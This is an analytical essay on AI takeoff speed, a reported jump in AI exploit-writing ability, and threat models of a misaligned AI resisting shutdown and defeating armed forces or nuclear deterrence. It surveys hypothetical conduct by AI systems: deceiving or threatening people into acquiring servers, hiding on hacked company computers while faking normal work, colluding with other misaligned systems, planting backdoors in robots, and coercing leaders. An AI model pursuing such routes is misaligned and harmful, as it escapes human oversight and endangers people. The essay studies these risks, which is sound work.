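The best recent example of a sudden jump is AI's ability to break into computers. To attack a program, a hacker has to find a weakness in it and then develop an exploit, a working method of using that weakness. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts on a test based on weaknesses in the Firefox browser. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, produced 181 working exploits on the same test, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity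 capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). A month before that announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them.

Anthropic hadn't specifically trained the new model to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the change to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

General ability, meanwhile, was rising steadily. Epoch AI found that the best public score on its capabilities index had risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024. Extending that line from the first of these models to June 2026 gives a score of about 161. Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162.5.

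Steady improvement can have this effect because an exploit may need many steps, all of which have to work. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, call the model's ability a "step-change". What worried them most was that it could do the separate parts of an attack and also combine them into a complete one. Suppose an exploit has ten steps, each with the same chance of success:

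| Success on each step | Success on all ten |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

As a model went from fairly good to very good at the single steps of an exploit, the number of exploits it finished would jump from almost none to a great many.

The jump looks smaller on broader measures. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released 16 days after the Mythos announcement, was about three months ahead.

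It is less clear that the model was much better at finding weaknesses. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious weaknesses publicly recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to organisations searching for them, and older models might have found many of the same weaknesses with that much money. In curl, heavily checked software that several AI scanners had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

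The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had noticed an acceleration before the jump. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and both new models then exceeded even the faster trend. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) also shows how quickly such a test can become too easy. Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's longest tasks every time, so they could no longer measure how much more it could do. It also completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, one in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. Those networks had no active defences, so the results don't show how it would do against a well-protected target.

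General progress may have been less smooth than the public index suggests. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that on Anthropic's internal version, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. The next model, Opus 4.7, was back near the trend. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method, reports that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.86 to 4.28, depending on the date chosen to split the old trend from the new one. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, saw no break in the overall trend once he allowed for the model's larger size and the time that had passed, but he thought AI had crossed a threshold in hacking. METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled suggests that the general trend also bent upwards, though much less sharply than the number of working exploits.

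A jump of seven months is tiny compared with the jumps in AI Impacts' study, but it is large for defenders. If they need nine months to prepare and have timed their work by the trend, such a jump would leave them only two months.

### Which predictions have held up

The record up to late 2026 supports Christiano's claim that weaker but useful systems come first. Several companies sell AI well short of superintelligence, and their revenue has grown several-fold each year. AI also sped up Anthropic's research before it could do all of that research itself, which is the kind of intermediate stage Christiano expected. No developer has pulled far ahead of the rest. Even in exploit development, GPT-5.5 was only about four months of progress behind Mythos Preview.

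Yudkowsky was right that particular abilities can arrive abruptly and may have little visible effect on the economy. AI took 14 months to master the hardest level of FrontierMath, much longer than the week in January that he described but still faster than most institutions can adjust. World output is growing far too slowly to double in four years.

Output figures can't yet show which man is right, because both would expect nearly normal growth at this stage. Normal growth will become evidence against Christiano if it continues after AI takes over most AI research. He recently gave superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, which is already hard to reconcile with his test. If it did arrive that soon, a four-year doubling could come first only if superintelligence then took several years to have its full effect on output.

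No one has tested Yudkowsky's claim about feedback either, because people still do part of the research. So far AI has sped up research moderately without setting off an intelligence explosion, but we can't infer from this what would happen once the research no longer depended on people.

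## How an AI could come to defeat a military, and how long that would take

For an AI, winning a war means destroying, disabling or deterring the forces that could shut it down, not just hiding copies of itself from them. It wouldn't have to occupy a country, and it might not have to fight if nobody dared to attack it.

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Jake Steckler groups the ways an AI could win into three routes, which it could combine. Steckler, a former US Army company commander who now researches military AI, thinks a takeover by force is improbable.

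| Route | What must happen | What takes physical time | What people would have to allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take control of existing weapons | The AI commands enough weapons, or disables what armed forces need in order to fight | Replacing offline equipment and its crews with machines that AI can operate | Handing control to AI without a reliable way to take it back |
| Build new weapons | The AI's factories produce enough to beat the forces against it | Building factories and power stations, and making parts | Mass production of robots, perhaps without knowing their purpose |
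| Get armed forces to stand down | Leaders order it and troops obey, or nobody dares to attack | Very little | Obeying the order or giving in to the threat |

All three routes require an AI that keeps running when people try to stop it, so arguments that AI could win usually start with that requirement.

### Territory safe from shutdown

Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that the main weakness of AI systems is that they run on servers. If everyone could see that the systems were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or switch off the few places that hold most of those servers. The systems would therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a site where they could safely run computers and factories, do research and make military equipment.

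He suggests several ways AI systems could get a headquarters. They could recruit people through deception, threats or promises of good treatment later, and have them rent servers and buy land. Those people would legally own the property, so the authorities would find it hard to detect the danger. Systems that found security holes in a company's servers could use the company's computers as their headquarters while faking the signs of normal work. If AI already operated drones and other weapons, it might defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government.

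AI systems could then expand a headquarters by earning money and buying more property and computing power. Karnofsky expects that governments would hesitate to attack a headquarters with enough weapons and human allies, as they do with many small countries today. They might know that the AI systems were gathering resources and behaving unethically without knowing how dangerous they had become. A huge population of AI systems could fit into a small space, perhaps underground, or be split across many sites.

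Karnofsky offers these only as speculative examples. The early steps are the most convincing, because they involve money, computers and persuasion, all of which AI systems can handle from a data centre. Going from a defended site to defeating the world's armed forces is much harder, and how long it takes depends on which of the three routes is available.

Christiano described a much faster version to Patel in November 2026, which *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises. A swarm of agents inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself out. Billions of superhuman copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet, and finally overthrow the US government. Christiano thought all of this could plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months, but stressed that the timing is very uncertain. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast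 With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is urgent to find out whether AI able to overthrow the government is three, six or 12 months away.

In this scenario the company itself serves as the AI's first headquarters, so the AI doesn't need to acquire one. But even at the fastest growth rate industry has achieved, a year is too short to build a large army of robots. A takeover this fast would have to rely on existing weapons, on control of things people can't do without, or on persuading armed forces not to fight.

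### Taking control of existing weapons

Cotra argues on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that people will have to depend on AI to protect them from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already need AI to find and fix weaknesses quickly enough. She thinks every country's military would eventually depend entirely on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries.

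The AI systems on all sides would probably have had similar training, and that training could easily reward them for undermining human control. Cotra suggests that if the systems running the US and Chinese militaries were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they had different goals. In her argument, each country could see the danger and still hand over control to AI, because refusing would leave it exposed to the others.

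Some of this pressure already exists. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports experts' advice that the US military must prepare for enemy AI agents that are fast, reckless and less closely supervised than its own. On the choice between machines and human operators, former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall said "let the AI do it", which Stassis (2026) used as a title. Militaries have also handed over control before when people were too slow. Since at least the 1980s, warships have had air defences that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves once someone switches on the automatic mode.

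That example comes from Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. Scharre expects automation to spread from air defence to much of the battlefield, with swarms of drones reacting to one another faster than people can follow. But he thinks this will take several decades. Armed forces are conservative, partly because they can't be sure what works until they fight a war, and learning to use a technology is usually harder than acquiring it.

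Steckler is even more doubtful that the US military will hand over control, mainly because of its size. It has over 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, in about 80 countries and territories. It has thousands of combat aircraft, tanks and artillery pieces, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. People operate most of this equipment, guard it physically and keep it off the internet. Steckler's own company had about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and other equipment. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

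The drones now in service do little to change this. Steckler says even those described as AI-enabled mostly have human pilots and use narrow AI instead of general-purpose models. People also have to switch them on by hand or load them onto catapults.

An AI could therefore seize the US arsenal only after the military had replaced much of it, and the military replaces equipment slowly. Some cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made horse cavalry obsolete. The Defense Department used 1970s-era 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. The Air Force recommended replacing the A-10 attack aircraft in 1986, and the dispute over whether to do so went on for decades.

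These examples are good evidence about peacetime, but a race between AI-run militaries wouldn't feel like peacetime. Steckler accepts this in a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026). He expects a total war with an equal opponent to remove most of the cultural, political and bureaucratic barriers to military AI. Some technical and industrial barriers would remain, because the US would still need to replace Chinese drone parts, expand its factories and redesign its training and supply lines. He worries that these changes might take longer than the war.

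Armed forces can also come to depend on AI without replacing any weapons. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, through a Palantir system, in Operation Epic Fury, this year's campaign against Iran. Most of the military AI that Steckler describes helps people process information for intelligence, targeting and logistics. He considers such software easier to build and spread than autonomous drones, although it also runs into institutional resistance.

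This makes his argument stronger against the claim that an AI could seize weapons than against the claim that it could disable an army. An AI that corrupted the software for intelligence and supplies couldn't fly a helicopter, but it might leave the crew without fuel or without a target. The effect would depend on how well units could manage without the software. If they still practised working from paper maps and radio orders, the attack might delay them by only days. They would have much more trouble if a generation of officers had never worked that way.

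The war with Iran also suggests that faster decisions don't guarantee victory. Steckler writes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes, but neither brought strategic success nor changed how the US fights. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, likewise concludes that air power failed even with AI's help. This is a reason not to equate intelligence with firepower, but it is less relevant to an AI defending itself, which would only have to prevent attacks on its computers and wouldn't have to force a country to accept its terms.

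A slow takeoff could leave the armed forces more vulnerable to this route by the end, even though it gives people more time to notice what is happening. If takeoff lasts 20 years, armed forces have time to hand much of their equipment over to AI before anyone discovers that the AI is misaligned. If it lasts one year, nearly all the weapons will still have human crews when superintelligence arrives.

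A company or government that wanted power for itself might not need to wait for this change. Cotra points out that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company that is a few months ahead could gain an enormous lead in ability. Police and armed forces might then have to rely on that company, because no other AI could protect them from the company's AI. The company could also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. To prevent this, she would require AI companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company.

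### Building new weapons

An AI that couldn't take over existing weapons might make its own. Steckler imagines it building autonomous factories, seizing automated ones or persuading people to do the work. The time this takes depends on the size of the force at the start and how quickly it doubles:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(final force ÷ starting force)

Suppose an AI had 10,000 armed robots and wanted 2 million, roughly one for each member of the US armed forces. Its force would have to grow 200-fold, or double 7.6 times. That would take 7.6 years if the force doubled every year, and 1.9 years if it doubled every three months. To reach 2 million within a year, it would have to double about every seven weeks.

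Published estimates of how fast automated industry could double vary widely. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder estimates how quickly an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. Building far more factories makes little sense today because nobody would be available to staff them. If factories could also produce their own workers, most of their output could go into building more factories. Binder used US government tables of purchases among about 400 industries to calculate that the whole system would take about a year to produce a second copy of itself, without any new technology.

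*The AI industrial explosion part 1*, from the technical series behind that article, tests how robust this result is. Even if robots cost ten times as much as expected and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the economy would double in just over two years. Construction delays and poorer ores slow growth but don't stop it. Some commenters suspect that advanced chips would slow growth more, because chip factories are complex and slow to build. The author doubts this but hadn't investigated it in detail. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months if producers change their methods to suit robots. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

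MacAskill and Moorhouse give a simpler example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If automated factories could build an equal number of new ones in two years, and three-quarters of them were doing so at any time, their number would double about every two and a half years. They think growth could eventually be far faster. A $100,000 robot that did the work of several people might pay for itself in under six months. Fruit flies, which also have to build brains and limbs, can double their total weight in less than a week, so physics allows very fast copying. But nobody knows how to make a factory that copies itself that quickly.

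| Basis | Doubling time | From 10,000 robots to 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical fast case | 3 months | 1.9 years |
| Binder, with adapted methods | 4–8 months | 2.5–5.1 years |
| Binder, with current methods | 1 year | 7.6 years |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's example | 2.5 years | 19 years |

Binder's rates apply to an economy that already consists mainly of heavy industry and robots. Today's economy would need several years to reach that state. In his model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. So the whole economy is unlikely to start doubling every year soon after human-level AI appears.

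However, 2 million robots are a tiny part of an economy, and existing factories could make them without the rest of the economy growing first. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that the world made 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with production doubling every six months, and 81,000 four-legged robots, with production doubling every ten months. The trend for humanoids is unreliable because the numbers are so small and most buyers want them for research or marketing.

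Denain and Rivière looked at how quickly production grew before and during past emergencies to see how much a sudden rise in demand could speed up that growth. The last column shows their wartime growth rates as doubling times.

| Product | Annual growth before | Annual growth during | Doubling time during |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65 times | 5 months |
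| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7 times | 16 months |

An army can be slow to give up old equipment even when industry is very quick to make new equipment. During the Second World War, some US cavalry still rode horses while American tank production was growing more than fourfold a year. The US increased production mostly by converting car factories. Ukraine's small attack drones were first made in artisan workshops, without factories, and production grew to over 2 million a year.

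Building new factories still delays the start of production. Denain and Rivière estimate that this takes six to nine months in China with no limit on spending, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a Western car plant takes six to ten months. Parts also limit production. The world now makes enough suitable precision gearboxes for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, so 2 million would take four years even if robots got every gearbox. Gearbox makers could expand, though, since they don't need the extreme precision or clean rooms of a chip factory.

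Denain and Rivière estimate that if demand for humanoid robots jumped at the end of 2027, production of 1.5 to 3 million a year would be clearly achievable three years later, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. They assume that ordinary people run the factories, and they leave out robots that help build more robots, so a superintelligent AI might do better. It could choose better designs and avoid mistakes, but it would still need time to make and install machine tools.

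Building 2 million flying drones would be much faster. The world already makes about 16 million a year, so 2 million is about six weeks' production, although most are civilian machines that would be little use in a war. The figure of 2 million robots is only a rough guide to what winning would take, because many soldiers never fight, one robot may be worth more or less than one soldier, and the AI has to beat only the forces that could reach its computers. If 250,000 robots were enough, getting there from 10,000 would take 4.6 doublings instead of 7.6.

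People would be involved in most of this production, at least at first. Making 2 million humanoids a year would take about four of the largest car factories and 8,000 to 24,000 workers, according to figures scaled down from Denain and Rivière's. Nobody could hide that from the workers, the suppliers or the neighbours. But it might not look like preparation for war, because companies would want the same robots for warehouses and building sites. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could get people to make large numbers of robots with hidden back doors, which the AI could use later. Customers would then be paying for the robots the AI planned to use, and spreading them around the world.

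Karnofsky mentions biological weapons, which don't require mass production, as one way an AI might overpower humanity. These could shorten this route a lot, but the AI would have to survive its own attack. Data centres need electricity, spare parts and repairs. If an AI killed the people who supply these before it had machines to replace them, it would soon stop running. To keep running, an AI would therefore still need many robots, even if it didn't need them for fighting.

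### Getting armed forces to stand down

An AI could try to avoid a fight by controlling the people who give armed forces their orders. Steckler describes an AI threatening, extorting or persuading political or military leaders into ordering their forces to stand down, and the forces would have to comply. The AI could also gain control of something so dangerous that resistance seemed too risky, and Steckler gives the US nuclear arsenal as an example.

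Using threats or promises to influence leaders takes the least time for physical work, because a leader can give an order in minutes and the AI doesn't need a factory. The AI needs information about the leaders, a way to reach them and a threat or promise that they believe. An AI that ran hospitals, payments and power stations could threaten to switch them off without owning any weapons. In Christiano's scenario, control of internet infrastructure comes just before the fall of the government.

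An AI might also be able to win without making a threat if the government trusted it, because nobody would order an attack on a system they believed was protecting them. In *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI convinces political and corporate leaders that it is safe. Discussing that scenario in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) says humanity's position would be grim once the first superintelligence had the trust of both its developer and the US government.

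The danger grows if people use AI to seize power, because they may already command troops. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the likeliest plotters. Advanced AI could give them a workforce loyal only to them, including systems whose secret loyalties would be hard to detect. Forethought advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This would also hinder a misaligned AI, unless the providers' systems cooperated, as Cotra fears.

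The main protection here is that people can refuse. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning that the US had launched five nuclear missiles. Protocol required him to report it to his superiors, but he didn't, because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. The warning was false. His case, which Rodriguez recounts, shows that one person's judgement can stop a chain of automatic decisions. But soldiers could also refuse a genuine order to bomb a data centre if they thought it was a mistake or feared what would follow.

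This protection weakens as armed forces automate. Binder expects an automated economy to need no workers to build weapons and ever fewer soldiers to use them. The government would then depend less on its citizens, who could no longer stop a war or a coup by refusing to take part. A military with 20,000 people and a million drones would be much easier to command against its members' will than one with 2 million people.

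Deterrence would be easier than conquest in some kinds of war. Scharre says drones have helped keep the front lines in Ukraine static by letting each side see the other gather forces for an attack. If that lasts, it would help an AI defend a headquarters but make it harder to expand from there. Whether an AI could deter nuclear-armed governments is a separate question.

### Do many obstacles make a takeover unlikely?

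Steckler grants that a sufficiently powerful AI could overcome any one of the obstacles he describes. But he argues that the worst scenarios are improbable by default because so many things have to go right for the AI. He calls this "compounding unlikelihood".

If a takeover needs six steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening regardless of the others, the chance that all six happen is 1.6%.

But the steps probably aren't independent. An AI that is clever enough to escape from its company's control is also more likely to be able to hide, earn money, deceive officials and break into military networks. To see how much this matters, suppose there is a 30% chance that AI turns out to be extremely capable, in which case each step is very likely to succeed. Otherwise each step is fairly unlikely. These invented numbers keep the average chance of each step at 50%:

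| | Extremely capable AI (30% chance) | Less capable AI (70% chance) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step succeeds | 95% | 31% | 50% |
| All six succeed | 74% | 0.1% | 22% |

The overall chance rises from 1.6% to 22%, although no single step has become more likely. An estimate made by multiplying has to use the chance of each step once all the earlier ones have happened. For example, an AI that has secretly taken over a leading company has a much higher chance of getting into the government's software than it had before.

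The three routes are also alternatives, so blocking one doesn't block the others. If each had a 10% chance of working and they were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be about 27%. If the same facts about AI decided whether all three worked, the chance would be closer to 10%, so here correlation helps Steckler's argument instead of hurting it. An AI could also combine routes, such as by using a few seized drones to make a threat believable.

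The argument is weaker still if the AI can wait. Karnofsky expects hostile AI systems to behave well most of the time and wait until they can win. An AI that can wait could hold off its attack until it can complete a missing step, so the slow replacement of weapons might delay a takeover without making it less likely.

Steckler's figures are more convincing as an argument about time. He says that removing the physical obstacles would take substantial time, during which the world would become more alert to the risks of AI. When steps have to happen in order, their durations add up. If an AI needs two years to place its back doors, three to make its robots and one to put them in position, people have six years to find out. This is a good reason to doubt a conquest by robots in 2027, but a weaker reason to doubt one in the 2030s. It applies least to the stand-down route, which needs hardly any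 construction.

An AI could win as soon as the quickest route to victory opened. It wouldn't help that the other routes were slow unless people had also secured the quick one. Offline weapons and human crews are therefore valuable because they are hard for an AI to seize, and because they give leaders a way to resist if an AI tries to frighten them into surrender.

### Defences improve as well

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that in *AI 2027* the AI gets stronger while its opponents do not. By 2030 in that scenario, the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms. Buterin argues that the second-strongest AI could by then install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings to protect people from a biological attack. He thinks such an attack would still be extremely dangerous but quite unlikely to kill nearly everyone.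 He would rather make the world less vulnerable in this way than rely on one dominant power to watch everybody, since a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack.

Kokotajlo agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular plan of attack if a company with a friendly AI did the preparing, but he doubts that such a company would exist. In his scenario the leading projects merge, or the first misaligned AI uses its lead to drive rivals out of business. He also thinks that a rival six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger AI could sabotage the rival's defences or think of an attack that the rival hadn't prepared for. Making its AI trustworthy would probably put a company more than three months behind.

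Tom Davidson of Forethought replied that six months wouldn't matter much if both the attack and the defence needed years of physical construction. Whether he is right depends on how fast the relevant capability grows. If the leader's factories double every year, a six-month lead gives it 1.4 times its rival's production, which a defender could well survive. If they double every three months, the same lead gives it four times its rival's production. The gap could be much larger in research. If AI progress were ten times its present pace, a system six months behind would lack five years of progress at today's rate. Davidson's reply is therefore fairly strong for robots and air filters, but weak for hacking and persuasion.

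The assumption of a friendly AI is the harder one to defend. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, thinks that several misaligned superintelligences would probably work together to overthrow humanity and share the results. If all the best AI systems were on the same side, they would also be designing the defences, and could leave out whatever would stop them.

Davidson suggested that a company could check on its AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defensive projects, asking human experts for their own list, and being suspicious if the AI had missed a good idea. Kokotajlo answered that experts always disagree about which projects matter most, so an omission would rarely convince enough people that the AI was hostile. He may be too pessimistic about a company whose staff are already worried, and he conceded that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted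 the AI. But the check would work only if people ran it before they came to rely on the AI's advice.

Defences also don't appear just because they are possible. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-encouraged delusions before these became a problem. Buterin's sensors and filters can be designed without superintelligence, so governments could start installing them now, while humans still control the factories and make the decisions. Buterin and Kokotajlo agree that there would be more time to build defences if powerful AI arrived later, and Buterin expects it to arrive after 2027.

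## Whether a short lead could beat rivals with nuclear weapons

The country with the best AI may be only a few months ahead of its rivals. That lead would make little military difference at the usual pace of progress, but in an intelligence explosion it could put the country's weapons a generation ahead. Its rivals' best protection might then be their ability to destroy its cities with nuclear weapons.

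### What six months is worth

technical lead = calendar lead × pace of progress

| Calendar lead | Normal pace | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 6 months | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | 4 years | 20 years |

The last three columns give the lead in years of ordinary development. METR's estimate for Anthropic this year is close to the "twice as fast" column, and a software feedback loop might reach the tenfold pace.

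The formula assumes that the rival stays the same number of months behind. This would happen if both sides accelerated in the same way, one after the other, and neither copied the other. If the leader reached a limit on further progress, the rival would reach it six months later and the gap would close.

A better design is also useless in a war until someone has built it and soldiers have learned to use it. The political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that military ideas from AI will almost always take time to put into practice, because they require engineering, production and exercises. Suppose the leader designs a far better drone and needs 18 months to build factories, make the drones and train units. A rival six months behind has the same design in month 6 and, working at the same pace,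 has its own drones in month 24. The leader is the only one with the new drones for just six months, and the rival has had about a year before then to notice the factories and prepare.

Software has much less of this delay, so a short lead is most dangerous in hacking and in the analysis of satellite images.

### Kokotajlo's argument and the flaw he found

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one side could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff. For the sake of argument, he accepted Christiano's picture of takeoff as being like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He still gave at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world.

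As evidence, he noted that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and that small, technologically advanced countries repeatedly defeated much larger ones during colonial expansion. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a three-year lead would be enough if technology advanced ten times as fast, and a lead of less than four months would be enough at 100 times the speed.

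A project could get so far ahead by using everyone else's published discoveries while keeping its own secret. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying would, since leaks and spying depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

Kokotajlo later found that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the world discovers 100 useful ideas a year and the leading project has 300 that nobody else has, which puts it three years ahead. If the pace rises to 1,000 ideas a year, rivals can find those 300 in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the project would need 3,000 secret ideas. He concluded that if the leader produces only a small part of overall progress, keeping a three-year lead through such a speedup would be almost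 as hard as extending a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

This flaw also limits the table above. A six-month lead grows into five years only if the leader's own secret work drives its acceleration. If most new ideas are available to everyone, the calendar lead shrinks as the pace rises, and the technical lead may hardly change. AI companies keep some ideas secret, as Anthropic's deletions from METR's report show, but nobody outside knows how much of the progress comes from them.

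Kokotajlo withdrew the argument but kept part of its conclusion. He still thought that a lead of four months to three years would be enough if a project could keep it. He also thought that a company doing about 30% of the relevant research at the start of a several-year takeoff would probably gain a decisive advantage. But he had come to picture such a company, perhaps already controlled by its AI, taking over its government through lobbying, activism and underhand methods instead of fighting it. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

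### The Gulf War comparison

In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technical lead can do. He writes that a US-led coalition defeated Iraq's army, then the fourth largest in the world, in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. If the intelligence explosion were rapid, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough.

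At the tenfold pace, a lead of two or three years would amount to 20 to 30 years of progress, enough to match the coalition's advantage. A six-month lead would amount to only five years of progress, a quarter or less of that advantage.

The coalition's troops also already had their better weapons and knew how to use them. The coalition spent more than five weeks bombing Iraq before the ground war began, and it wanted to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, not to rule Iraq. The war is good evidence that much better equipment can win a conventional battle quickly, but it is weak evidence of how an army would do with better designs and its old equipment, or against an enemy with nuclear weapons, which Iraq didn't have.

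Aschenbrenner believes the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear weapons. He suggests that better sensors could find submarines, that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage nuclear forces, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He points out that Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99% of about 300 Iranian missiles in one attack. At that rate, about three missiles would get through, and if they carried nuclear warheads, they could destroy three cities.

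### What would have to fail for deterrence to fail

Nuclear deterrence rests on a secure second strike, a force that can retaliate even after a surprise attack. Fearon illustrates the power of deterrence with North Korea, which has 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous. An invasion would still be too dangerous if AI made the United States many times richer.

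In an interview with Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, recorded in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed whether AI could take this protection away. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the enemy's weapons, stop the order to fire them, or shoot down whatever was launched.

**Submarines** are the hardest to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar hardly works through seawater, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellites and underwater drones. But covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and the defender could jam them or play recordings of submarines as decoys. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain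 reliable for 20 years and beyond. A single submarine that survived an attack could carry as many as 200 warheads.

**Mobile launchers**, which Russia and China drive between hiding places, are much better targets for a search using AI. The United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine, and AI could greatly reduce the area to search and bomb. The defender could respond with netting, dummy vehicles and faster driving, none of which needs advanced AI. Lalwani and Winter-Levy give no date for when launchers might become easy to find, because they expect hiding to improve each time searching does.

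They are least certain about **command links**. Some bunkers are 700 metres underground and could survive a direct hit, but hackers might disable warning systems or delay an order. Even a completely successful attack on these links might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which their commanders open if they believe the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

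**Missile defence** has to hit hundreds of warheads in under 30 minutes, as they travel at 20 times the speed of sound among cheap decoys. Winter-Levy says US planners are discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A country could get around even a perfect shield by smuggling a bomb in or sending one by underwater drone.

A disarming attack has to succeed nearly everywhere at once. Here is an invented case:

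| Target | Number | Chance of destroying each | Chance of destroying all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | 6 | 95% | 74% |
| Mobile launchers | 100 | 99% | 37% |
| Silos | 300 | 99.9% | 74% |
| Everything | 406 | – | 20% |

As with Steckler's obstacles, the overall chance of success would be higher if the results were linked, but one undiscovered weakness in a shared method of detection could then ruin the whole attack. The attacker couldn't rule this out in advance, because a realistic test would look like the start of a war. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply believe an AI that claimed to know where all of China's weapons were.

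An attacker might strike even if it expected some of its rival's nuclear weapons to get through. According to Winter-Levy, most academic experts think that losing even a few cities would make victory meaningless. But US policy has long put more weight on limiting the damage, and losing two cities is very different from losing 20. So AI could make an attack more tempting even if the attacker still risked losing cities.

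Lalwani and Winter-Levy's assessment is convincing for a gradual takeoff, where defenders have time to answer each advance. They accept that a fast takeoff could change their conclusion. Winter-Levy says this depends on whether AI produces a military advantage faster than rivals can adapt. He adds that a sudden improvement in analysing existing intelligence could be invisible to the other side, unlike a new missile shield. Testing and political approval would still slow the attacker down. The most plausible attack by a side with a short lead would therefore combine hacking with better tracking of the defender's forces, before the defender knew they had become vulnerable.

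### If AI made weapons much cheaper

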